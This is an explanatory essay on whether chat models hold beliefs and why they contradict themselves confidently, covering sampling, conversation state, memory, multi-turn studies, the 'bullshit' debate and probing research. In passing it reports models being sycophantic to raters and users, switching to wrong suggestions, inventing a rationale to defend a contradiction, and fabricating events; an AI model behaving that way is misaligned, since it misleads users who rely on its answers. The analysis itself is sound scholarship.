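# How language models and people differ in holding beliefs, and why models contradict themselves with confidence

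## How a chat model answers, and what it is to hold a belief

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word or fragment is likely to come next in a passage. By repeating that prediction, it can write whole paragraphs. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models that the companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. These assistants answer factual questions fluently and confidently, but their answers sometimes contradict one another. Researchers and philosophers disagree about why. Some think a language model does not keep track of what is true. Others think that it has beliefs, that it speaks as whatever character the conversation suggests, or that people are not much better.

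Suppose a user planning a trip asks a chat model whether Rome or New York is further north. The model correctly answers that Rome is, at about 42 degrees of latitude against New York's 41. Twenty turns later, after questions about flights and hotels, the user asks which coat to pack, and the model writes that New York has much colder winters because it is well to the north of Rome. When the user points out the contradiction, the model replies that both statements are accurate, since Rome is further north on the map and New York is further north "in climatic terms", although climate has no bearing on which city is further north. A person who talked like this would seem to be bluffing or to have stopped listening. Whether either description fits a language model depends partly on how it produces a reply.

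### How a model makes a reply

The model starts from the transcript, which contains the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and usually some instructions from whoever runs the service. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a number. The model passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, in which each position in the text can use information from the positions before it. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The reply ends when the software picks a token that marks the end.

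*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) formally describes how a model generates the next token. Given the text so far, *c* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ), the model computes a probability distribution *P*(· | *c*) over the vocabulary, and the next token *w*ₜ₊₁ is sampled from it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

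Suppose the text ends with "The city further north is", and the model gives a probability of 0.70 to "Rome", 0.25 to "New York" and 0.05 to everything else. In about one run in four, the answer will be New York. "New York" is then part of the text the model continues, and the most likely continuation is one that supports it. The finished answer can read as firmly as the correct one would have, and its wording doesn't show that "New York" had a probability of only 0.25.

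The 0.70 is the probability of a word at a certain place in a sentence, not the model's degree of belief about geography. If the model could equally well have begun with "By latitude, Rome", the probability of "Rome" as the first word would drop, even though nothing to do with geography had changed.

Developers have traditionally been able to adjust how tokens are drawn, for instance by lowering a setting called temperature to favour the most likely ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that such settings only change how the program explores the probabilities and don't add a test for truth. This control is disappearing from the newest models, so some variation from run to run is unavoidable. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the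 setting whenever the model reasons before answering.

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. In post-training, developers first train the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. They then let it produce many answers, have people or an automatic grader score them, and adjust the model's weights (the stored numbers that its arithmetic uses) to make the kinds of answer that score well more probable. In mathematics or programming, the grader can often check whether the answer is correct. In much ordinary conversation, the score reflects what a rater prefers, and a rater can prefer an answer that is wrong but agreeable and seemingly thorough. This is one suspected source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. After post-training,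 the model still produces one token at a time, but with different probabilities. Its weights stay fixed during a chat, whatever the user types.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

In a plain chat, only the transcript carries over from one turn to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a conversation sends the earlier messages again with each new one. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the developer supplies the opening lines, including the assistant's "Who's there?", and the model continues from there. That line doesn't have to have been written by a model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says explicitly that earlier assistant turns can be synthetic. Either company can also store the conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but OpenAI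 still charges for the earlier text as input on every turn.

When the user in the invented case asks about coats, the model can draw on its weights, which hold whatever it learned in training about Rome and New York, and on the words of its first answer, some thousands of tokens back. It has no separate record of having settled the question, so it must arrive at a position again, this time in the middle of a passage about cold weather.

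A chat model reads its own earlier replies as part of its input, and errors in them can make its later answers less accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by giving models a task that ran over many turns, planting wrong answers in the earlier turns at varying rates, and measuring accuracy at a fixed later turn. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Alibaba's Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every previous answer in the transcript was wrong. The weakness therefore depends on how a model is run and is not inherent in next-token prediction.

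Models now commonly write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate it in tokens in the usual way, and the answer then depends on both the reasoning and the visible chat. Whether the reasoning remains available on later turns depends on the model. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, those older than GPT-5.6 by default receive the earlier messages without the reasoning behind them, while the GPT-5.6 family by default receives both. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all previous turns, while the small Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5 keep only the current turn's. Changing models partway through a chat can also remove earlier reasoning. Neither company shows users the raw text, and Anthropic offers at most a summary written by a different model. If the reasoning is gone when a user asks "why did you say that?" on the next turn,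 the model composes a new reason from the visible conversation.

Long chats raise another difficulty because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Some chat applications drop the oldest messages first, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes. A newer technique, compaction, replaces older turns with a summary. It can keep the most recent turns word for word, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. If the summary leaves out the remark about Rome, the model may later contradict it and be unable to notice.

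Saved memory extends the record beyond a single chat. ChatGPT has kept notes since April 2024, at first mainly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember that". OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that a background process began drawing on past conversations in 2025, and that the 2026 version also revises stored notes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that they went. Of the features in these products, this is the closest to a standing record that is updated as the world changes, but it is selective. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats. The examples OpenAI gives are facts about the user, such as a camera, a diet or a home town, and a record of the model's own factual claims would be a different feature.

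### Kinds of self-contradiction

A model contradicts itself when it asserts a claim and also asserts its denial. Saying "I was wrong about New York" is not a contradiction, because it withdraws one of the two claims. The model in the invented case contradicted itself because it withdrew neither claim.

A model can contradict itself within one reply. For example, it writes that New York is further north than Rome, gives their latitudes as 40.7 and 41.9 degrees, and concludes that Rome is further north. It answered before working the problem out, and ordinary generation cannot go back and delete the answer. Anthropic gives much the same reason for letting Claude reason first, because without that step Claude has no scratch work and no chance to check a result or change approach halfway.

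Contradictions across turns, like the one about the coat, are more puzzling because the first claim is usually still in the text the model reads. A separate conversation doesn't include that claim, so two people can ask the same question and get opposite answers. Random sampling or a small difference in phrasing may be enough to cause this. The two conversations share only the model and its weights, so asking the same question repeatedly in new conversations is a good way to find out whether the weights favour one answer at all.

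A model can also go back and forth on a single claim. The user asks "are you sure?" and the model reverses itself, then the user objects again and the model returns to its first answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examines this in four-turn conversations built around repair, the linguistic term for how speakers signal and fix problems in a conversation. Some models almost completely resisted correction, even when it was appropriate, while others easily accepted inappropriate corrections. Each tested model was unreliable in its own way, so the popular view that chatbots always cave in is too simple. A model that never changes its answer won't contradict itself under questioning, but it also won't correct a wrong first answer.

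### Belief, credence, justification and knowledge

To believe something is to take it to be true. Philosophers generally treat a belief as a standing state. A woman who believes that Rome is north of New York still believes it while she sleeps. Her belief affects what she says when asked, how she would bet, what else she concludes (for example, that midsummer days are longer in Rome) and whether a map that showed the opposite would surprise her. What she says is only one sign of her belief, and a weak one, since liars and actors assert things they do not believe. On one account, chat models are also playing a part.

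Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. On one view, a believer must have something inside it that represents the world as being a certain way and guides reasoning and action. On another, it is enough to be disposed to talk and act in the right pattern. Both views are hard to apply to language models. The first requires someone to look inside the model, and the second requires the pattern to be reasonably stable, which self-contradiction puts in doubt.

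Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and rational credences obey the rules of probability, among them:

credence in *A* + credence in not-*A* = 1

Someone who gives 0.9 to "Rome is further north" and 0.9 to its denial breaks the rule, and can lose money by it. She should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Rome is further north, and 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so if she buys both, she spends $1.80 and gets $1.00 back.

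A model that firmly asserts both claims looks like this bettor, but its credence may have changed between the two answers, or its firm tone may never have reflected a credence at all. The second possibility is a question about calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy.

A belief is justified if it is reasonable to hold. Some philosophers think this depends on the reasons the believer could offer, and others think it depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief. A language model might do better by the second standard than by the first. For example, it might answer 95 out of 100 geography questions correctly, which suggests that its process is reliable, but give reasons that had nothing to do with how it arrived at any of the answers.

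Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, but most philosophers have thought this definition incomplete since Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. A man who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has good grounds for a true belief about the time, but he doesn't know the time because he is right only by luck. The same worry applies to a model's correct answer when sampling again could easily have produced the opposite one.

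### Three senses of tracking the truth

The complaint that models "keep no track of what is true" conflates three abilities, and a speaker can have one without the others.

One aspect of holding a belief is having an inner state that varies with whether a claim is true. In a language model, such a state would be in the activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute as it reads. If these differ in a regular way between true and false sentences, on many topics and regardless of phrasing, the model has such a state. Researchers test for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that nothing inside the system separates a true continuation from a false one. Their description of sampling does not establish this, because a program would output a list of probabilities for the next token whether it assigned them using something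 like an accurate internal map or by word association alone. The disagreement is about what happens in the layers before a token is sampled.

Holding a belief also involves letting that inner state govern what one says. A liar has the inner state but contradicts it. A model might likewise carry a signal that Rome is further north than New York and still answer "New York", because the surrounding text or a habit from post-training outweighed the signal. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions from three benchmarks and presented the possible answers over several turns rather than all at once. Sometimes a model first declined to choose and was then offered a suggestion. If a grasp of the right answer had been steering its replies, it should have accepted correct suggestions more readily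 than incorrect ones. The models switched to both at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. Guo, Yan and colleagues call this blind switching. The models may have had no relevant inner state, which is plausible for questions they had just declined to answer, or they may have had one that did not affect the reply. We cannot tell which from their behaviour alone.

The remaining ability is to keep the state, and the speech that depends on it, steady through a conversation. A steady state changes when relevant evidence arrives and not otherwise, so steadiness is compatible with admitting a mistake. It is also different from remembering what was said. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models constraints to follow during long dialogues and checked separately whether the models could still recall them. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could recall the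 constraint but had stopped applying it. Without one especially brittle model, the share was 84.4%. The problem was far from universal, since scores for retaining the constraints ranged from 62.4% to 100%. Most of the constraints were also instructions, about format or role for instance, and breaking an instruction is not the same as dropping a belief. Only the factual-memory items come close to the case of Rome and New York.

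## The view that language models do not track truth

Some computer scientists and philosophers say that chat models contradict themselves because they don't track truth. On this view, a model that puts Rome north of New York and later puts New York north of Rome never had an opinion on the matter, so it hasn't changed its mind or forgotten anything. It wrote text that suited a question about latitude, and later text that suited a question about coats. Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their argument for this view on how the program works, while the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for a similar view based on the program's purpose.

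### Text generation as a walk

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a model's vocabulary as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in which the points are tokens and the lines carry probabilities. Writing a reply is then a random walk from token to token, along lines whose probabilities change as the text grows. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability lies on the step to "Paris", and the program takes that step without checking anything about France. On this account, the end of a reply is only the place where the program stopped, even if it reads like a conclusion.

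People write in stock phrases and familiar framings, so the walk returns to some regions of the graph much more often than others. A model can therefore give the same answer a hundred times in a row. The answer recurs because it is probable, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn against inferring conviction from the repetition ("Mode persistence is not belief").

They conclude from this picture that nothing inside the system separates true continuations from false ones, since the program draws both from the same probabilities by the same procedure. On this view, a hallucination, the usual name for a fluent statement that the model has made up, is not a malfunction, because the program is doing exactly what it does when it is right. Its output is accurate when the probabilities happen to match the facts, or when something outside the model, such as a search engine, constrains it. A bigger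 model estimates the probabilities better and so writes more fluently, but they think it is still doing the same kind of thing. Similarly, they think document search, tools and added memory make a system more convincing without bringing it closer to knowing anything.

### Seven differences between human and machine judgment

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages, pair each with something that happens in a language model, and call the gap at each stage a fault line. The three fault lines most relevant to belief are grounding, motivation and metacognition.

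Grounding is the connection between words and the things they stand for. People start from what they see, hear and feel, and from other people, while a model starts from text. A speaker's voice and distance can make it obvious that "say that again and see what happens" is a threat, while a model that has only the transcript may treat the words as neutral. A person who had only the transcript would lack the same cues, which weakens the example. Quattrociocchi gives a better one in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, where he imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis typically sounds, but has never encountered a body. Many recent models also accept images and sound, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that such a model still receives only numbers computed from the images and does not explore the world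 with a body.

The best-known argument about grounding is a thought experiment that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out an answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. Chat models now give sensible advice about bears because their training text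 contains plenty of it, so the story was a poor forecast of what they would be able to write. But Bender and Koller were making a claim about understanding, which good advice doesn't refute.

It is less clear that grounding matters to whether a model can believe that Rome is north of New York. Most people who know this learned it from a map or a book, and many of them have visited neither city. A defender of the octopus argument would say that these people have at least walked north and been in cities. Such experience may be necessary for understanding the sentence as people do, but that doesn't show that a system without it must treat the sentence and its denial alike.

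People and language models differ in motivation. People want things, and a false belief can keep them from getting what they want. A traveller who expects a warm winter in New York will be cold. A model has nothing at stake, and according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues its training only minimises prediction errors. They argue that training on human ratings makes it behave as if it had preferences without giving it any. They cite research in which a model said that one should not harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing her for the same purpose. Someone weighing the harms would be unlikely to judge harassment worse than torture. The answers look more like learned responses to particular words, as one would expect if post-training had changed only what the model writes. But one odd pair of answers is weak evidence for such a general claim, because people's moral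 judgments also change with the wording of a question.

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking. People notice when two of their beliefs conflict, go back to check, and sometimes decline to judge. Even young children can say that they don't know. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that language models have no metacognition. In their view, when a model writes "I'm not sure", it is producing a phrase like any other, and the phrase isn't based on a signal of doubt. They also argue that a person can refrain from judging while a model must always predict. A model must produce a token, but it need not produce a claim. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. The design of the program doesn't settle whether a model writes it mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong, but researchers can measure this.

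The remaining differences concern parsing, experience, causality and value. People take in a situation as a whole, while software cuts text into pieces and can split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". Models have associations between words in place of people's memories of events and early sense that solid objects don't pass through one another. People reason about what causes what, but models, on this account, only detect what tends to occur together. A person's judgment also expresses who they are, and others can hold them to it, whereas a model has no such commitments and faces no consequences for contradicting itself.

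Quattrociocchi supports this general view with experiments. In one, described in Scientific American, he and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience. This shows that people and models give different reasons. It is weaker evidence about how the models arrived at their ratings, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer.

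### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces evaluation. Someone using a search engine gets a list of documents and has to decide which to trust, while someone asking a chat model gets one finished answer and feels they know something without having judged it. They think this happens even when the answer is correct, because the user still hasn't evaluated it.

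Fluency and confidence make the substitution easy because people ordinarily treat both as signs that a speaker knows the subject. In a mock-trial study that the paper cites, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. This shortcut works fairly well between people, since bluffers often hesitate or get details wrong, but it is less reliable with a chat model, which can be fluent about anything.

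Quattrociocchi gives two different accounts of epistemia. The paper calls it architectural and distinguishes it from users' misplaced trust, but in Scientific American he calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". If the flaw is in how people interpret fluent text, it could occur with any fluent source and would tell us little about whether the source has beliefs. The architectural account assumes that a model cannot form or revise beliefs, which the arguments about generation were supposed to establish.

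### Bullshit as a technical term

The philosophical sense of "bullshit" comes from a 1986 essay by Harry Frankfurt. A liar has a view about what is true and tries to lead the listener away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make this town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts, or about what he takes the facts to be, but deceives them about his "enterprise". In Fisher's example, the politician lets his audience think that he is describing the town.

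In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that the output of ChatGPT and similar programs is bullshit in this sense. Soft bullshit, as they define it, is speech whose speaker is indifferent to its truth but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about what they are up to. Hard bullshit includes an intention to mislead people about this. They argue that chat models are indifferent to truth, and so produce at least soft bullshit, whether or not the models have intentions. If a model has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say what is true. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing, human-sounding text rather than to say what is true. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, because it would require treating the program's function of seeming like a person as an intention to deceive.

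They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model was trying to perceive something and got it wrong, which may lead engineers to try to repair its inputs. The word also suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false, but in their view the program is bullshitting even when it is right.

Fisher objects that a thing without a mind is not a speaker, so it can't be a careless speaker. When wind in the trees makes a sound like "shhh", nobody thinks the wind has told them to be quiet or that it was indifferent to the truth. She therefore proposes a definition of bullshit that doesn't require a mind. A system bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. She argues that language models can bullshit in this sense but don't have to, because developers can add safeguards.

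Fisher's example is a question about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave a full account in which photographers were at the scene and Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November, it answered the same question by saying there was no documented incident of the kind. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had started checking its possible answers, though she leaves the cause open. OpenAI might equally have trained the model to deny strange stories about famous people, and it could then have denied this one without assessing anything. Fisher's definition is still an improvement, because it replaces an argument about whether machines can be indifferent with a question about what a particular program does before it answers.

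### How the view explains confident contradiction

The case of the coat fits this view well. When the user asks which city is further north, the likely continuation is a statement about latitude, which correctly places Rome further north. Twenty turns later the conversation is about cold winters. People often associate cold with the north when they write, so "well to the north of Rome" is a natural description of New York. Each reply fits the text around it, and the program has no step that compares the new claim with the old one. When the user complains, the model can only generate more plausible text, such as "in climatic terms", the kind of phrase people write when defending a claim.

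Models sound confident for a similar reason. Encyclopedias and textbooks mostly state facts without saying how sure the writer is. A model that has learned to continue such text will write the same way, whether or not what it writes is true.

But the claim that nothing compares the two replies goes too far, because the first is still part of the model's input when it writes the second. Writers don't often contradict themselves within a few pages, so a good predictor of text should give a low probability to a sentence that conflicts with an earlier one. Training on text therefore encourages something that functions as a comparison, even though nobody built one in. The best-scoring model in Zhu and Yuan's tests kept to its constraints throughout long dialogues, which would be hard to explain if models only matched the latest few lines.

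The view also explains consistency and contradiction in the same way, by saying that the text the model produced was probable, so it can't predict which will occur in a given conversation. To predict that, one would have to know what the model computes to arrive at its probabilities.

### KaBLE, a test of how models report beliefs

An experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 may look like direct evidence that models cannot tell what is true. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues gave 24 language models a test called KaBLE ("Knowledge and Belief Evaluation"), with 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou illustrates the findings with an example. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction of the brain he believes people use. The correct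 answer is 10%, since the question is about his belief. ChatGPT instead asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

The newest of the 24 models were more than 90% reliable at judging whether statements were true or false but had trouble when a sentence began with "I believe that", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* (2025). An earlier version of the research, *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), reports 86% accuracy on factual scenarios for 15 models. Accuracy fell to 54.4% when the user stated a false belief in the first person, compared with 80.7% when the false belief belonged to someone else.

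KaBLE tests how models handle reports of belief, not whether they have beliefs of their own. A person could fail it by being too eager to correct people, or pass it while holding no opinion about the brain. Zou concludes that the models' picture of the user is incomplete and inconsistent. He also says that current systems know a lot of facts, a claim that Quattrociocchi and colleagues would not accept.

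The results count against the claim that models are insensitive to truth. A model that only matched the user's words would repeat the belief he had just stated, whether it was true or false. The models had particular trouble when the belief was false, so they were responding to the falsehood, or at least to signs of it. Those signs might be superficial. The 10% myth often appears in print next to a correction, and post-training may reward models for correcting users. Models scored much better on other people's false beliefs, even though the logic of the question is the same, which suggests that habits of this kind are part of the explanation. KaBLE therefore can't show that a model has a general sense of what is true, but it doesn't support the idea that truth makes no difference to what models write.

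### What follows from the training objective

The arguments from generation and from bullshit both rely on a fact about training. In the first stage, developers adjust the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a passage of tokens *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ, the loss is:

loss = −[log *P*(*w*₁) + log *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + log *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)]

The loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next, whether or not the text is true. If a passage wrongly places New York north of Rome, a model that expected the passage to be correct will have a higher loss on it than a model that expected the error.

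Training may still give a model an inner state that varies with truth, because the formula specifies what the model must get better at but not how. Suppose a passage about Rome and New York reads "Of the two cities, the one further north is", and the next word is "Rome". A model that gives each city a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit for that word, while a model that gives Rome 0.95 has a loss of about 0.07 bits. Information about latitude would help with this prediction, and also with sentences about midsummer daylight, the height of the Pole Star and aircraft routes. A single representation of where cities are would improve all of these predictions, so training tends to favour one if the model can form it.

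A model could not predict text just by memorising which token follows each passage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible passages of only ten tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Almost every passage a model processes is new, so it has to compute the next token's probabilities from something more general that it learned. Describing the model as a walk on a graph leaves out this computation, which is where any representation of facts would be.

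Evolution offers a parallel to the training of language models. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), who deny in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that language models have beliefs, note that evolution shaped the brain for survival on little energy, not to produce ultimate knowledge. People have beliefs all the same, because an animal that represents where the cliff edge is will tend to live longer. Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that a belief is by definition a mental state and that machines have no mental states, so crediting machines with beliefs is a category mistake. Someone who thinks that a belief is a pattern of dispositions will reject that definition. Even if the definition is right, a model might have an inner state that tracks latitude and affects its answers, whatever that state is called.

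The argument from usefulness also has limits. Training text includes myths, fiction and lies, so a model has to represent what different people would say to predict it well. The best continuation of "My uncle swears that we only use" is "10% of our brains". A model might learn who tends to claim what without ever forming a general distinction between true and false. A truth-related state is plausible because representing facts helps prediction, but researchers have to look inside the model, for instance with probes, to find out whether it has one.

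Post-training also weakens the premise, because it rewards correctness wherever a grader can check the answer. On the related point of training on human ratings, Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such training merely adjusts statistical tendencies. That is accurate, but it would also be accurate if the adjustment had led the model to represent the facts more accurately.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate the objection that true text is often more probable than false text. They accept that this could make a chatbot more accurate than chance, but argue that it would still have no intention of conveying truths, just as a good human bullshitter says many true things because they help to convince. This reply is sound, but their argument only challenges the link between a model's inner states and what it writes, and leaves open whether those inner states exist. A politician bullshitting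 on a visit to a town may know that the town owes its wealth to a coal mine. A model could likewise represent the latitudes of Rome and New York correctly and still count as bullshitting if that representation did not govern what it wrote. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that such representations exist, but no one can establish this from the loss formula or the sampling procedure.

The view is strongest on whether a model keeps to one position throughout a conversation. The first stage of training rewards consistency only to the extent that the training text is consistent. Much of that text is consistent for pages at a time, but it also includes arguments in which people give way and dialogues in which one speaker adopts whatever the other has just suggested. The models that Guo and colleagues tested accepted correct and incorrect medical suggestions at nearly the same rate, much as one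 would expect if the latest suggestion counted for more than any settled view of the answer.

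## The view that language models have beliefs

Philosophers who think that language models may have beliefs start from the idea that accurate beliefs are useful. In a passage that *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann point out that playing board games, investing and getting from Prague to Toronto all push people to form accurate beliefs. Predicting text could push a language model to do the same, and they call it a "very live possibility" that models have beliefs. They regard the question as largely empirical, but evidence can answer it only if we know what counts as a belief, and philosophers disagree about that.

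### What makes something a belief

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe interpretationism as roughly the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, unlike apples. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), give a version based on prediction, in which a system has whichever beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough on the assumption that it is rational, regardless of what is inside it.

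An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may believe it won't rain, or he may expect rain and not mind getting wet.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to cases where a language model invents a name for something new. They find this behavior easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing its internal mechanisms. This gives anyone who thinks interpretationism might be right some reason to be somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

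For an interpretationist, a contradiction matters to the extent that it makes the model's answers harder to predict from its supposed beliefs. Suppose a model says Rome is north of New York in 98 conversations out of 100, and also correctly answers related questions about daylight and the Pole Star. An interpretationist would conclude that it believes Rome is further north and that its contrary answers are mistakes. If its answers instead change with every rewording, no belief about which city is further north predicts them, so on this view the model has no such belief.

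Dispositionalism, a closely related view, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. A model might be disposed to treat Rome as further north than New York when the subject is latitude, but New York as further north when the subject is cold weather. A dispositionalist can describe these dispositions exactly, but has no simple answer as to which city the model believes is further north.

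Language agents are programs that use a language model to plan and act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that they have beliefs and desires under all viable versions of interpretationism and of a narrow form of dispositionalism. Many versions also imply that simpler systems that produce no language have beliefs. Some might even imply that thermometers do, which is one reason to add further conditions.

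According to representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes that Rome is further north only if it has an inner state that represents Rome as further north and plays the right part in what the system does. A representationalist can accept that a model believes one thing and says another, because the inner state might stay the same while something else produces the sentence. But the state still has to guide behaviour reliably. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), doubt that a state would count as a belief if it guided the model's answers under some phrasings of a question and not others.

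### Whether chat models qualify

Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for belief. They are confident that models represent the world, but much less sure that models act on those representations in the way belief requires.

One of their main examples of representation is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or describe the board, but a probe could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well after an opening move they had left out of its training, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

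The probe might have detected information that the model never used. Researchers can test this by editing the activations as if a square had changed colour and seeing whether the model's predicted moves change to suit the new board. Goldstein and Levinstein take such experiments to show that a model's representations can affect its output. A representation of a game board is much narrower than a general sense of what is true, but it refutes the claim that a program trained on sequences can only learn which symbols follow which.

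Goldstein and Levinstein take their evidence about action partly from coding agents, which can break a large task into steps, write code, run tests and change the plan when something fails. We can naturally describe such an agent as believing there is an error in a certain file and wanting to fix it, but they give several reasons for caution. The agent's goals come from the user's prompt. Each session starts afresh, except in some products that now save memory. The agent's behaviour may also come from a mix of training and instructions that doesn't form a single set of goals. They leave the question open, and call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

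Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as arguing that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever call their position the "Whole Hog Thesis". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as saying that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on par with humans, and that its use of language reflects underlying mental states. They think observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a whole set of attitudes to it at once.

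On this view, the mistake about the coat is one odd remark in a long and otherwise intelligible conversation, and we don't conclude from an odd remark that a person has no beliefs. But the argument depends on inferring that a model believes its answers from the fact that it answers questions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would reject that inference, since a good bullshitter also answers questions and makes suggestions.

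### Four conditions on an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a stricter test in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They doubt that a model's behaviour is enough to reveal stable beliefs. A researcher can offer a person a dollar for a correct bet, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. However, researchers can read every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. They set four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

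The first is accuracy. On questions that the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, the state should usually match the facts. Otherwise it couldn't help explain why the model does so well. The questions have to be easy, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy. But easy truths also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online, and a state that matches the facts might track one of those properties instead of truth. One probe scored over 80% on common facts but only 40–60% once Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

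Coherence requires the state to respect logic and meaning. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. The same consistency should hold for longer sentences that combine several claims. Coherence isn't enough for belief, because a state that tracked what is true in an imaginary world could be perfectly coherent.

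Uniformity means that the same kind of state marks truth across different subjects. A state that distinguished true claims from false ones about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities, would not meet this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly practical. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use what they had learned from cities to find out what it believed about a job applicant.

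The last condition is that the model uses the state to decide what to do, which Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate with an imagined experiment. A user who is leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state to choose. In practice this is hard to test, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is doing. For example, accurate beliefs would also help a model deceive someone.

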